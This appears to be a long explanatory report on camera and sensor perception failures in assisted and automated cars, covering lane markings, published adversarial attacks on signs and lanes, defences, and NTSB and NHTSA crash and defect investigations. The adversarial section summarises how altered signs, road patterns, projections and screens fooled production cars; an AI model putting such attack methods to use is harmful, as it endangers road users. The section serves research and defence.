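Road authorities have to decide whether to adapt roads to these systems. Better markings would help human drivers and cars already on the road, including those that will never get new software. Van der Kooij suggests that authorities consider more profiled markings. *Assessing Pavement Markings for Automated Vehicle Readiness*, a US report based on tests of camera systems, recommends improving and maintaining markings to reduce crashes, especially those where cars run off the road.

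Based on the SLAIN figures, repainting could reduce the total number of misses by roughly a third at most, if it lowered the miss rate for the faintest lines to that of the brightest. This assumes that the faint paint caused the extra misses, rather than something else about those roads, such as broken surfaces or overhanging trees.

The main objection to improving road markings is cost. Mosböck, a road-marking executive quoted in Global Highways, wants better lines throughout Europe but doubts that road authorities can pay for them everywhere, so he would start with the main long-distance routes. Much of the network may already be good enough. Chaudhary reports that Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road agencies, surveyed 25,000 km and found that most motorways and highways could support automated lane positioning. Austroads' *Road marking practice to support new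 and future vehicles* adds that lane guidance, though imperfect, already brings significant safety benefits.

Chaudhary places more of the responsibility on manufacturers. On the same well-kept roads, one car detected almost every lane and the other little more than half, so an authority that repainted to suit the weaker car would be paying to fix a problem that a competitor had already solved. Cameras and software may also change before the new markings wear out. Some mismatches are unrelated to paint, such as when a car's system switches off in lanes narrower than 3 m.

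Authorities cannot easily plan around such limits, because manufacturers do not publish them in detail. A manual may say only that the system does not work in "too narrow" lanes. Chaudhary recommends that authorities test cars on their own roads and take the results to the manufacturers.

Researchers are also working on software that can handle poor lane markings. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) describes a project in which researchers used an instrumented vehicle on live motorways to find out what causes lane-detection errors. They then developed an improved algorithm and tested it on a closed motorway with deliberately altered markings.

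The European Union's rules on intelligent speed assistance (ISA) allow for missing, vandalised and badly placed speed signs. They describe ISA as a "best-effort" system and leave the driver responsible for obeying the limit. Road authorities are responsible for fixing some errors, and a Dutch trial programme, Brainport Bereikbaar's *Never drive too fast again with ISA cars* (2022), stresses that signs and digital speed maps must be in order as well as the car. Other errors can be fixed without roadworks. Al-Ani proposes that cars ignore any limit that does not exist in the country where they are driving, which would have removed every 100 mph reading in Thatcham's test.

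## Deliberately altered roads and signs

Instead of waiting for errors to occur during test drives, researchers can alter a sign, a road surface or a roadside picture until a car's vision software makes a particular mistake. Computer scientists call the altered thing an *adversarial example*. A successful experiment proves that the software can make the mistake and lets other researchers repeat and study it. It doesn't measure how often the mistake happens in ordinary driving, because the researchers looked for conditions that would fool the software, and most drivers may never encounter them.

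### Stop signs that disappear

According to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), Eykholt and colleagues were the first to study how well sign-reading software handles deliberately altered signs. In 2018 they put black and white stickers on real signs, and the software read a stop sign as a speed limit. The software was a research model and no car acted on the reading, although MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic* describes this as tricking a self-driving car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial sign reader, using altered speed-limit signs.

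Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked whether such results hold for cars on sale. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign from a detector and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They used a stop sign and a 25 mph limit sign. One car read both signs and the other three read only one, which gave five pairings of car and sign. On each pairing, the researchers tried two versions of every method, designed against different research models, for a total of 30 combinations.

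The cars recognised every unaltered sign but missed the altered signs in two of the 30 combinations (6.7%), both with the same car approaching a stop sign. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when researchers applied a method developed on one research model to another. The two figures are not fully comparable because the original papers mostly counted single camera frames, while Wang and colleagues counted an approach as a success only if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

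Some cars keep a traffic sign in memory after it disappears from view. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars tested still had the sign in memory. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once during the approach, so an alteration must prevent recognition the whole way.

Suppose a car has five separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an alteration fools it half the time. The chance of hiding a real sign for the whole approach is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. The chance that a fake sign registers at least once is 1 minus that, or about 97%. By a similar calculation, one published method that hid a stop sign in 57% of frames would hide it for a whole approach only 6.6% of the time.

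The calculation treats each chance as independent, but these errors tend to persist from one moment to the next. In the road tests, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three. Memory also doesn't explain all the results. One car dropped the stop sign from memory within 20 seconds, yet none of the altered signs fooled it, and the car they did fool had a long memory.

The low test speed probably made it harder to hide the signs from the cars. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 m from the sign. The approach took about 22 seconds, instead of under four seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had far more time to recognise the sign than they would on a road.

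### Patterns that cars read as signs

If a car's memory of the signs it has detected makes real signs hard to hide, it should also make the car easy to fool with fake ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two production cars, using printed patterns that most people do not take for signs. Each car drove past the patterns ten times per set-up while an observer in the back seat watched its display. In 97% of the passes, the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing.

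The road test recorded only what the cars displayed, so it does not show whether either would have braked. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, where a fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Fake signs made with older methods never made it stop, because the detector recognised them only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

A further test suggests that people and software disagree because people rely heavily on the word "STOP", while the detector relies more on shape and colour. When Ma and colleagues left the word off their generated signs, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but the detector still found one 82% of the time. Leaving out the shape or the colour reduced the detector's rate more. Software that relies on these features may also misidentify ordinary objects that no one has altered. *bAdvertisement* (2022) shows a Tesla that mistook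 a Burger King sign for a stop sign, and another that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

### Marks and shadows that move the lane

Altered road surfaces can affect steering directly. In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues put small markings that a driver would hardly notice on the ground in front of a Tesla Model S with 2018 software. The car's lane detector identified the markings as a lane line, and at a crossroads the car steered towards oncoming traffic.

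The researchers blame the detector's sensitivity. A detector that can pick out badly worn paint may also respond to marks that are not paint, so improving its detection of faded lines could make this mistake more likely. Tesla did not consider the scenario realistic and said that drivers were expected to take over, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The crossroads also had no lane lines, so it was outside the conditions that lane centring is designed for.

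*Dirty Road Can Attack* studied roads that do have lane lines. It added dirt-like patterns to the road in 80 scenarios from recorded drives and calculated how openpilot would steer. The car left its lane in at least 97.5% of cases, after about 0.9 seconds on average, too quickly for most drivers to correct. In a simulator, it hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming lorry every time.

The researchers also tested a real Toyota Camry running openpilot, feeding the lane error directly into the software without putting anything on the road. At 28 mph, the car hit cardboard boxes beside the lane in all ten runs. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same faulty lane estimate. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact, and the automatic brakes never came on. Cardboard reflects radar weakly, so the brakes might have worked better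 with a real lorry.

In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024), lane detectors mistook bright patches inside a real shadow on the road for lane markings. Simulated cars running openpilot broke traffic rules in up to 100% of runs, and a real car fitted with openpilot's hardware left its lane.

Ordinary marks can have similar effects. Zhang and colleagues ran openpilot in a simulator at up to 45 mph through some of their scenes of shadows, reflections and road damage. In a scene with tyre marks, the software repeatedly lost the lane and the car hit a wall. They counted any sideways movement of more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds as a failure. A shift that size would take a car out of a narrow local lane but not a motorway lane, so some of the failures would be harmless on a wider road.

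### Pictures taken for real objects

A detector that works from single images may mistake a flat picture of a pedestrian for a real one. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested the Mobileye 630, a camera device that warns drivers, and two versions of the Tesla Model X. The Tesla braked for an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. It also stopped in the middle of the road when a stop sign appeared in a digital billboard's advertisement for 125 milliseconds, or two to three frames at 20 frames a second. The Mobileye device, which cannot brake, gave false alerts. The minimum display time needed is uncertain, because a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) gives 420 milliseconds for the Tesla.

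The Teslas' other sensors should have detected no object where the image was projected. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the cars acted on the camera alone because Tesla preferred a needless stop to a missed pedestrian. Jing and colleagues point out that projections work only in the dark and are easy for drivers to notice. Tesla has also since replaced the software the cars were running.

Printed pictures can fool vision systems even in daylight. *bAdvertisement* found that the Mobileye device accepted a sign hidden in a printed advertisement as real, and that it ignored colour and context. In *PHANTOM* (2025), research detectors identified flat, distorted pictures as vehicles. One detector's internal response to the pictures closely matched its response to real vehicles, with a correlation of about 0.97.

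Pictures can change where an end-to-end system drives, even though it has no list of objects to corrupt. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, simulated a car with a screen on its back driving ahead of a camera-based automated car. On 34 of 39 routes, images on the screen diverted the automated car to a destination the researchers had chosen, while it still obeyed traffic rules. Outside simulation, they tested this only on a small model car. A passenger in a driverless taxi might not notice such a diversion, and a test that counts only crashes would miss it.

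### Defences and their limits

Cleaning up the camera image before it reaches the detector has worked badly as a defense. *Dirty Road Can Attack* tested five such methods. At settings mild enough for normal driving, attacks using altered roads still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Training on difficult examples helps only a little. In *LanEvil* (2024), it improved lane detection under misleading light by 3.76%.

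Requiring two sensors to agree works better, provided the same trick cannot fool both. In simulated motorway driving, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* gave openpilot false distances to the car ahead, false lane curves, or both. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented.

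| Protection | False distance | False lane curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking that uses the false data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Driver, limits on steering and braking commands, and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |

When both errors occurred together, the driver alone did better than the driver with emergency braking. The braking system had priority, so it could override a driver trying to steer back into the lane. The 100% figure is also a best case, because the simulation assumed that the separate sensor was always right. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a lidar system report a vehicle that was not there. In every successful trial the planner stopped the car, sometimes so abruptly that a following driver would probably have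 hit it.

Requiring radar to confirm the camera would also make a car ignore some real pedestrians, and radar cannot help with signs. A stored map can help the car check some signs. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021) gives the example of a stop sign on a motorway where the last limit was 120 km/h, which the car should treat as implausible. Maps can also expose a false lane line, but *Dirty Road Can Attack* warns that small errors in the car's estimated position would cause false alarms because real lane lines would not match the map. A map that the car builds as it drives is a weaker check because it comes from the same cameras. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes roadside interference that causes errors in such maps.

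Checking detections over time already protects cars to some extent. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a finding that a detector can miss objects more than 70% of the time without affecting a complete system that also tracks objects and plans a path. Requiring a sign to stay in view for half a second would block a fake sign flashed for 125 milliseconds, but a car traveling at 30 mph would read every real sign about 7 m later. The rule would not stop a printed pattern, which stays in view.

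Nassi and colleagues built a check that uses only the camera to test whether an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings look right. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of the false objects with no false alarms. But cars process billions of frames, so an error rate too low to show up in those tests could still produce frequent false alarms on the road.

### A threat or a stress test

Nassi and colleagues see a practical danger in these results because someone could display a false image from a distance, with cheap equipment and no expert knowledge, and leave no evidence at the scene. Research on fake signs supports their view, since the attacks worked on two current cars whose software the researchers could not inspect. The evidence that hiding signs is a practical danger is much weaker. Most of those alterations failed on production cars, and anyone who can reach a stop sign can cover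 it with a bag, which would hide it from human drivers too.

Most of these experiments also left out the lidar and detailed maps that driverless taxis usually have, so their results apply mainly to driver-assistance systems. A driver using one can ignore a false speed limit on the dashboard but may not have time to correct sudden steering.

Other researchers use altered objects mainly to find weaknesses. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) presents its misleading vehicle patterns as useful for testing and training. Fraunhofer IKS notes that stickers, snow, branches and graffiti already change signs on ordinary roads, and that a few leaves or a reflection can cause a misreading.

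Results from designed patterns may not apply to ordinary dirt. A computer search may try thousands of patterns to find one that fools a detector, and random dirt may almost never look like that pattern. For everyday safety, the simulated crash on tyre marks is more informative than the 97.5% success rate of the designed road patterns, even though the crash came from a single scene. An engineer who finds a weakness with a designed pattern still has to test worn, dirty and shadowed versions of the same road or sign to learn whether ordinary drivers will encounter it.

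## Crash investigations: a misread lane and unseen obstacles

Some perception errors on ordinary roads have led to deaths. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructs selected crashes from vehicle logs, road surveys, phone records and interviews. It then names a probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame or liability and cannot make carmakers or regulators follow its advice.

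The investigations are most reliable about how a car moved, because cars log their speed, steering and braking several times a second, and less reliable about what the software detected. In two of the four crashes described at length below, investigators never obtained the camera record that might have settled what the software detected, so part of the explanation for those crashes is inferred.

### Mountain View: a car steers out of its lane

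On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, was commuting south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, had been active for nearly 19 minutes. Ahead, the lane to his left split off to leave the freeway. Between the two lanes was a gore, a wedge of pavement that traffic is not supposed to enter. It was 192 m long and widened to 5.3 m at its far end, where a concrete barrier stood.

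Investigators recovered data from the last ten seconds before the crash from a memory card in the car. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

| Time before impact | What the log records |
|---|---|
| 10 to 6 s | The car follows another at 64 to 66 mph, about 25 m behind it. The cruise speed is set to 75 mph. |
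| 5.9 s | 171 m from the barrier, Autopilot turns the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. It detects no hands on the wheel. |
| 3.9 s | 114 m from the barrier, the car is inside the gore. It no longer detects a car ahead and starts to accelerate from 61.9 mph. |
| 0 s | The car hits the barrier at 70.8 mph. |

The car gave no alert as it left the lane. The collision warning and automatic brakes did not respond to the barrier either, because Tesla had designed them to detect vehicles. NHTSA's tests of such systems at the time used only vehicle targets, at speeds up to 45 mph. An intact crash cushion would probably have saved Huang's life, but another car had wrecked the one in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the state had not replaced it.

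The NTSB concluded that Autopilot steered into the gore because of limitations in the software that processes its camera images. Autopilot follows the lane its vision system predicts, and it steered out of the lane, so the prediction must have been wrong. The NTSB said it did not know exactly why.

Worn paint is the best-supported explanation. Four days after the crash, investigators filmed the site at the same time of day. The line between Huang's lane and the gore had faded along the first half of the gore, where the car steered left, while the line on the far side of the gore was easier to see. Tesla's engineers suspected that Autopilot had briefly lost its lane, picked up the stronger line on the left, or both. This would be the error described earlier, in which the software mistakes a more distant line for the edge of its own lane.

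Sunlight may have contributed. The sun was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction and 26 degrees above the horizon. This caused only minor glare for a human driver, and the investigators could still see the lines, but they could not determine the sun's effect on the camera.

At the board's public meeting in February 2020, NTSB staff said a combination of faded lines, bright sun and an unusually close car ahead likely explained the steering, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. A car 25 m ahead hides part of the road from the camera. However, the staff said they could not pinpoint the cause. NTSB investigator Don Karol told the board that the crash had badly damaged the car's computer, so video that might have explained the steering was unavailable, according to The Almanac, a local newspaper.

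### The earlier swerves

Autopilot had apparently made the same mistake before. The car's log shows that the automation steered left during Huang's morning commute on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and steered back within two seconds. The log had no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred from his usual route and timing that both swerves happened near the gore. A text message he sent to a friend on 19 March supports the inference for that day. He wrote, in Chinese, that Autopilot had again nearly put him into the median where State Route 85 leaves the freeway.

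The NTSB examined only the hour between 9 and 10 a.m. on 15 days of driving, so it may have missed other cases. Lawyers representing Huang's family in a lawsuit later gave a higher count, according to The Washington Post's *In 2018 crash, Tesla's Autopilot just followed the lane lines* (2024). They told a court that internal Tesla data showed eleven swerves at a similar location in the months before the crash. They said the car corrected itself seven times and Huang had to intervene four times.

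Repeated errors at one spot suggest a lasting cause there, such as the faded line. But Huang passed the gore at roughly the same time each morning, so the sun could also have caused them.

The NTSB also considered whether stripes inside the gore would have helped. Highway authorities can paint diagonal lines or chevrons there, but California had not done so at this site. Tesla told investigators that stripes would not have changed the steering with the software installed at the time, and the NTSB found that their absence probably did not contribute to the crash. Tesla's answer is credible partly because the company could otherwise have blamed the road. The finding does not cover the faded line.

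Tesla had released an update to its vision processing nine days before the crash, but 13 attempts to send it to Huang's car failed because of a poor connection. In June 2018, Tesla added an immediate alert for drivers whose hands are off the wheel when the software detects unusual lane lines. The NTSB could not say whether these changes would have prevented the crash.

Tesla argued that the driver had used Autopilot on an unsuitable road. It had instructed drivers not to use automatic steering where lane markings were absent, faded or ambiguous, and its lawyers called the line at the gore "faded and nearly obliterated". However, drivers could switch the software on wherever it detected lane markings. Akshay Phatak, a Tesla engineer, argued in testimony that this requirement already restricted where drivers could use it. The NTSB wanted Tesla to limit the system to the conditions it was designed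 for, because a driver cannot easily tell when a line has become too faint for the camera.

### Tempe: a pedestrian without a past

Five days before Huang's crash, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists what the system recorded.

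| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
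| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The car had 11 cameras, but the classifications came first from radar and then from lidar, so this was not a camera error. The woman becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact. The case is still relevant to camera systems because the fault lay in how the software used the classifications, and a camera-based detector can change its classification of an object in the same way.

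Two design rules kept the car from predicting the woman's path correctly. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's type changed, so it could no longer work out where the object was heading. It also based its predictions on what each type of object normally does, expecting vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane and treating unknown objects as stationary. For more than four seconds, as she walked steadily towards the car's lane, every path the software predicted for her lay outside that lane. In the Apollo simulations described earlier, a similar failure occurred when the software kept losing track of a pedestrian.

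The software could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk, but only by measuring their movement while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not allow for jaywalking.

### The one-second pause

The system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added the delay because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

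After the pause, the car was designed to brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The car had a much better chance of avoiding the crash in the seconds before the pause than during it. When the pause began, the car was about 22 m from the woman. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, or only to about 35 mph if the limit on how quickly braking could build up had also applied. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away, much more than the distance it needed to stop.

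Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever Uber's system took control. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, and the emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. But Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, which is hard to guarantee at night.

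After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassifies the object. Uber also allowed the system to brake as hard as its limits permit when braking can only lessen an impact, and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia: stationary cars at motorway speed

Two crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars running BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both:

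- In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. The speed limit was 70 mph.
- In Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, on 3 March, another Mach-E hit a stopped car at 72.4 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The impact pushed that car into a second stopped car, and both of their drivers died.

Both crashes happened at night, and the logs from the two Fords show no braking or steering by the system or the driver to avoid the collisions.

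Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, even one that it has detected. NHTSA puts the threshold at 62 mph, and both cars were traveling well above 65. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the rule does not apply to a car that stops after the sensors have detected it moving.

Ford told the NTSB that it chose this design because the software may mistake signs, overpasses or bridge supports for stopped vehicles, and unnecessary sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. At higher speeds the car has to identify obstacles from farther away, where it is more likely to pick the wrong target. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

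Automatic emergency braking is a separate system, and Ford's has no such speed cut-off for vehicles. It brakes only when camera and radar data together give high confidence that the obstacle is real. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that level of confidence at high speed, at night, with a stationary target and other vehicles manoeuvring nearby. Most of those conditions applied in both crashes.

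The NTSB largely accepted this technical explanation. It found that both situations were probably beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle, although a recent federal safety standard covers such situations. It criticized Ford for letting the automation run in conditions where a known weakness could be fatal. Drivers could use hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, but above 65 mph the cruise control would not respond to a stopped vehicle. The owner's manual did not mention this 65 mph cutoff.

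The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation issue guidelines for setting such systems' maximum speed based on what they can handle. It asked Ford to require working emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, because drivers could turn that braking off and keep using the automation. It also asked for tighter control of speeding. Ford's speed assistance was optional and let drivers set a cruise speed up to 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB found that had the car in the Philadelphia crash been going 45 mph, its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

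Ford's trade-off between missed obstacles and false alarms would remain under these proposals, but at lower speeds. Ford's argument is a good reason not to brake hard for every doubtful object at 75 mph, but a weaker reason to allow hands-free driving at that speed.

The records do not show whether the San Antonio car detected the Honda. The module that should have stored the detections, the system's confidence in them and pictures from the forward camera recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the module lost power suddenly. Data from another module show that emergency braking was on but never triggered. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it with too little confidence to trigger the brakes. The cruise control would not have slowed the car even if the detection had been confident.

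### Drivers who did not catch the error

In all four crashes, the person who was supposed to correct the automation was not watching the road properly. In Mountain View, a game was open on Huang's phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play, though investigators could not tell whether he was holding it. The road ahead was clear, with traffic cones near the barrier. When the car began to accelerate, a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would have had just enough time to stop.

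The car had probably made the same error at the same place on 27 February and 19 March, but those swerves ended harmlessly because Huang corrected them within two seconds. On 23 March he did not respond in almost six seconds.

The Tempe operator looked down towards the centre console for about five of the last six seconds and looked up one second before impact. She said she had been looking at the tablet that displayed information about the automated system. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. The agency found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact.

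In San Antonio, the driver spent most of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the car's central screen, probably at navigation directions. He looked at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

The cars were poor at detecting this inattention. Tesla's software measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. It could wait three minutes before its first alert when the car was following another on a highway. It issued no alerts in the last 15 minutes of Huang's trip, although his hands left the wheel several times for more than ten seconds.

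Ford's system tracked the driver's gaze with a camera but sounded an alert only after the driver had looked away for five continuous seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could watch the road only about 4% of the time without receiving an alert. In San Antonio, the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen.

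The automation gave little warning of the hazard itself. The Mountain View car gave none, and the alert in Tempe came too late to help. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot warned its driver about half a second before it hit a parked fire engine at 31 mph. The NTSB cannot say whether the San Antonio car issued a collision warning, because the module that would have stored that data recorded nothing.

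In the Culver City crash and the two Ford crashes, the car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before the automated car reached it. The automation held its speed in the Ford crashes and accelerated into the open space in Culver City. Huang's Tesla also accelerated once it was in the gore, because it was no longer following a car. Adaptive cruise control speeds up when it detects a clear lane, so missing an obstacle can make the car go faster as well as fail to brake.

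Crossing lorries have caused similar crashes. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across its path, and the Tesla's driver died. In Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer, and its driver also died. The NTSB blamed both crashes on the lorry drivers' failure to give way and the Tesla drivers' reliance on the automation.

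### What a few crashes cannot prove

The investigated crashes tend to combine a perception failure, little or no warning and an inattentive driver, partly because there is usually no crash for the NTSB to investigate when a driver catches an error. The February and March swerves became known only because Huang later died. These cases therefore don't show that drivers usually fail to correct the automation, or that most errors are dangerous.

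The NTSB also investigates only some crashes. By March 2019, it had begun investigating four involving Autopilot, while NHTSA had 14 Tesla crashes under investigation in early 2020. Some crashes may go unnoticed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff read the driver's post on an online forum.

These cases also can't show how often such errors occur. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but that figure is of little use without knowing how often someone crossed the road at night in front of a car. Each crash also involved a particular version of the software, and the companies later changed some of it.

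Human drivers make similar mistakes. Vehicles had struck the crash cushion at the Mountain View gore at least five times in the three years before Huang's crash, one of them fatally. A Toyota Prius travelling at more than 75 mph had wrecked the cushion 11 days before his crash. In 2016, a Greyhound bus driver on the same highway mistook a poorly marked gore for a connecting lane on a dark, rainy morning and drove into a barrier, killing two people (Claims Journal, 2017). To tell whether Autopilot made this mistake more often than people do, investigators would need to know how many cars had passed such gores safely with and without Autopilot.

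## Defect investigations and recalls: blinded cameras and closed lanes

The NTSB reconstructs single crashes and usually cannot tell how many other cars have the same fault. NHTSA, which can order recalls, looks for faults that recur across many cars. Its Office of Defects Investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which it gathers complaints and crash reports and questions the manufacturer. If its concerns persist, it opens an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this step as required before the agency can seek a recall. Companies can also recall vehicles on their own initiative, as Waymo has done several times.

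The evidence in these files varies in quality. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance or an ADS switched on. Owners' complaints can also cover dangerous moments that didn't end in a crash, but they are often unverified. In a recall report, the company itself describes the fault, usually in a sentence or two.

### Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust

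On 17 October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in poor visibility, after four reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the cars had entered areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD on. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone. The investigation covered every Tesla equipped with FSD, about 2.4 million cars.

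On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis of 3,203,754 cars, having counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

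If a Level 2 car fails to detect another vehicle, the driver can still avoid it, and a warning about poor visibility should prompt the driver to watch for it. These cars failed to detect the vehicle and warned the driver too late or not at all.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA has not published Tesla's reasons.

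Nine crashes is probably an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Investigators are also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Calculating a crash rate would also require knowing how far the cars drove in such conditions. In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, split by driving mode, but those figures would not separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in clear conditions.

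### How degradation detection is meant to work

Tesla's earlier cars used radar as well as cameras. When the company began to drop radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars in a software update. Tesla has not published the design, but the questions in NHTSA's July letter indicate the main steps:

1. Glare, fog or dust comes into the cameras' view.
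2. The software recognises that it can no longer see well enough. It appears to use a classifier, trained on example scenes, that triggers when its score passes a cut-off.
3. The software either keeps driving or prepares to hand over control.
4. It alerts the driver.
5. It switches off, perhaps after slowing down or steering.

The agency asked how long each step takes because the delays add up. At 71 mph, a car is 32 m from an obstacle one second before impact. If the alert comes then, a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to respond, the average takeover time in the earlier calculations, will not have touched the brake when the car hits.

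A useful warning has to come before the obstacle is in sight. If fog limits the view to 100 m, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to respond can stop within that distance only from 49 mph or less, at the braking rate used earlier. At 50 m, the limit is 29 mph. So a warning achieves little in thick fog unless the car or the driver also slows down, even when there is no obstacle ahead.

Drivers can see fog, but they may not realize that glare is impairing the cameras, because a person with a sun visor may still see the road well. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to avert the hazard themselves.

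The detection cut-off involves the same trade-off as the threshold for emergency braking. Suppose visibility is poor during 1% of driving time, and the software recognises 90% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 2% of the clear ones. In 1,000 minutes, it gives 9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones. Drivers who get two false alarms for every correct one may start to ignore them, and a manufacturer has a reason to make the alarms rarer or less intrusive.

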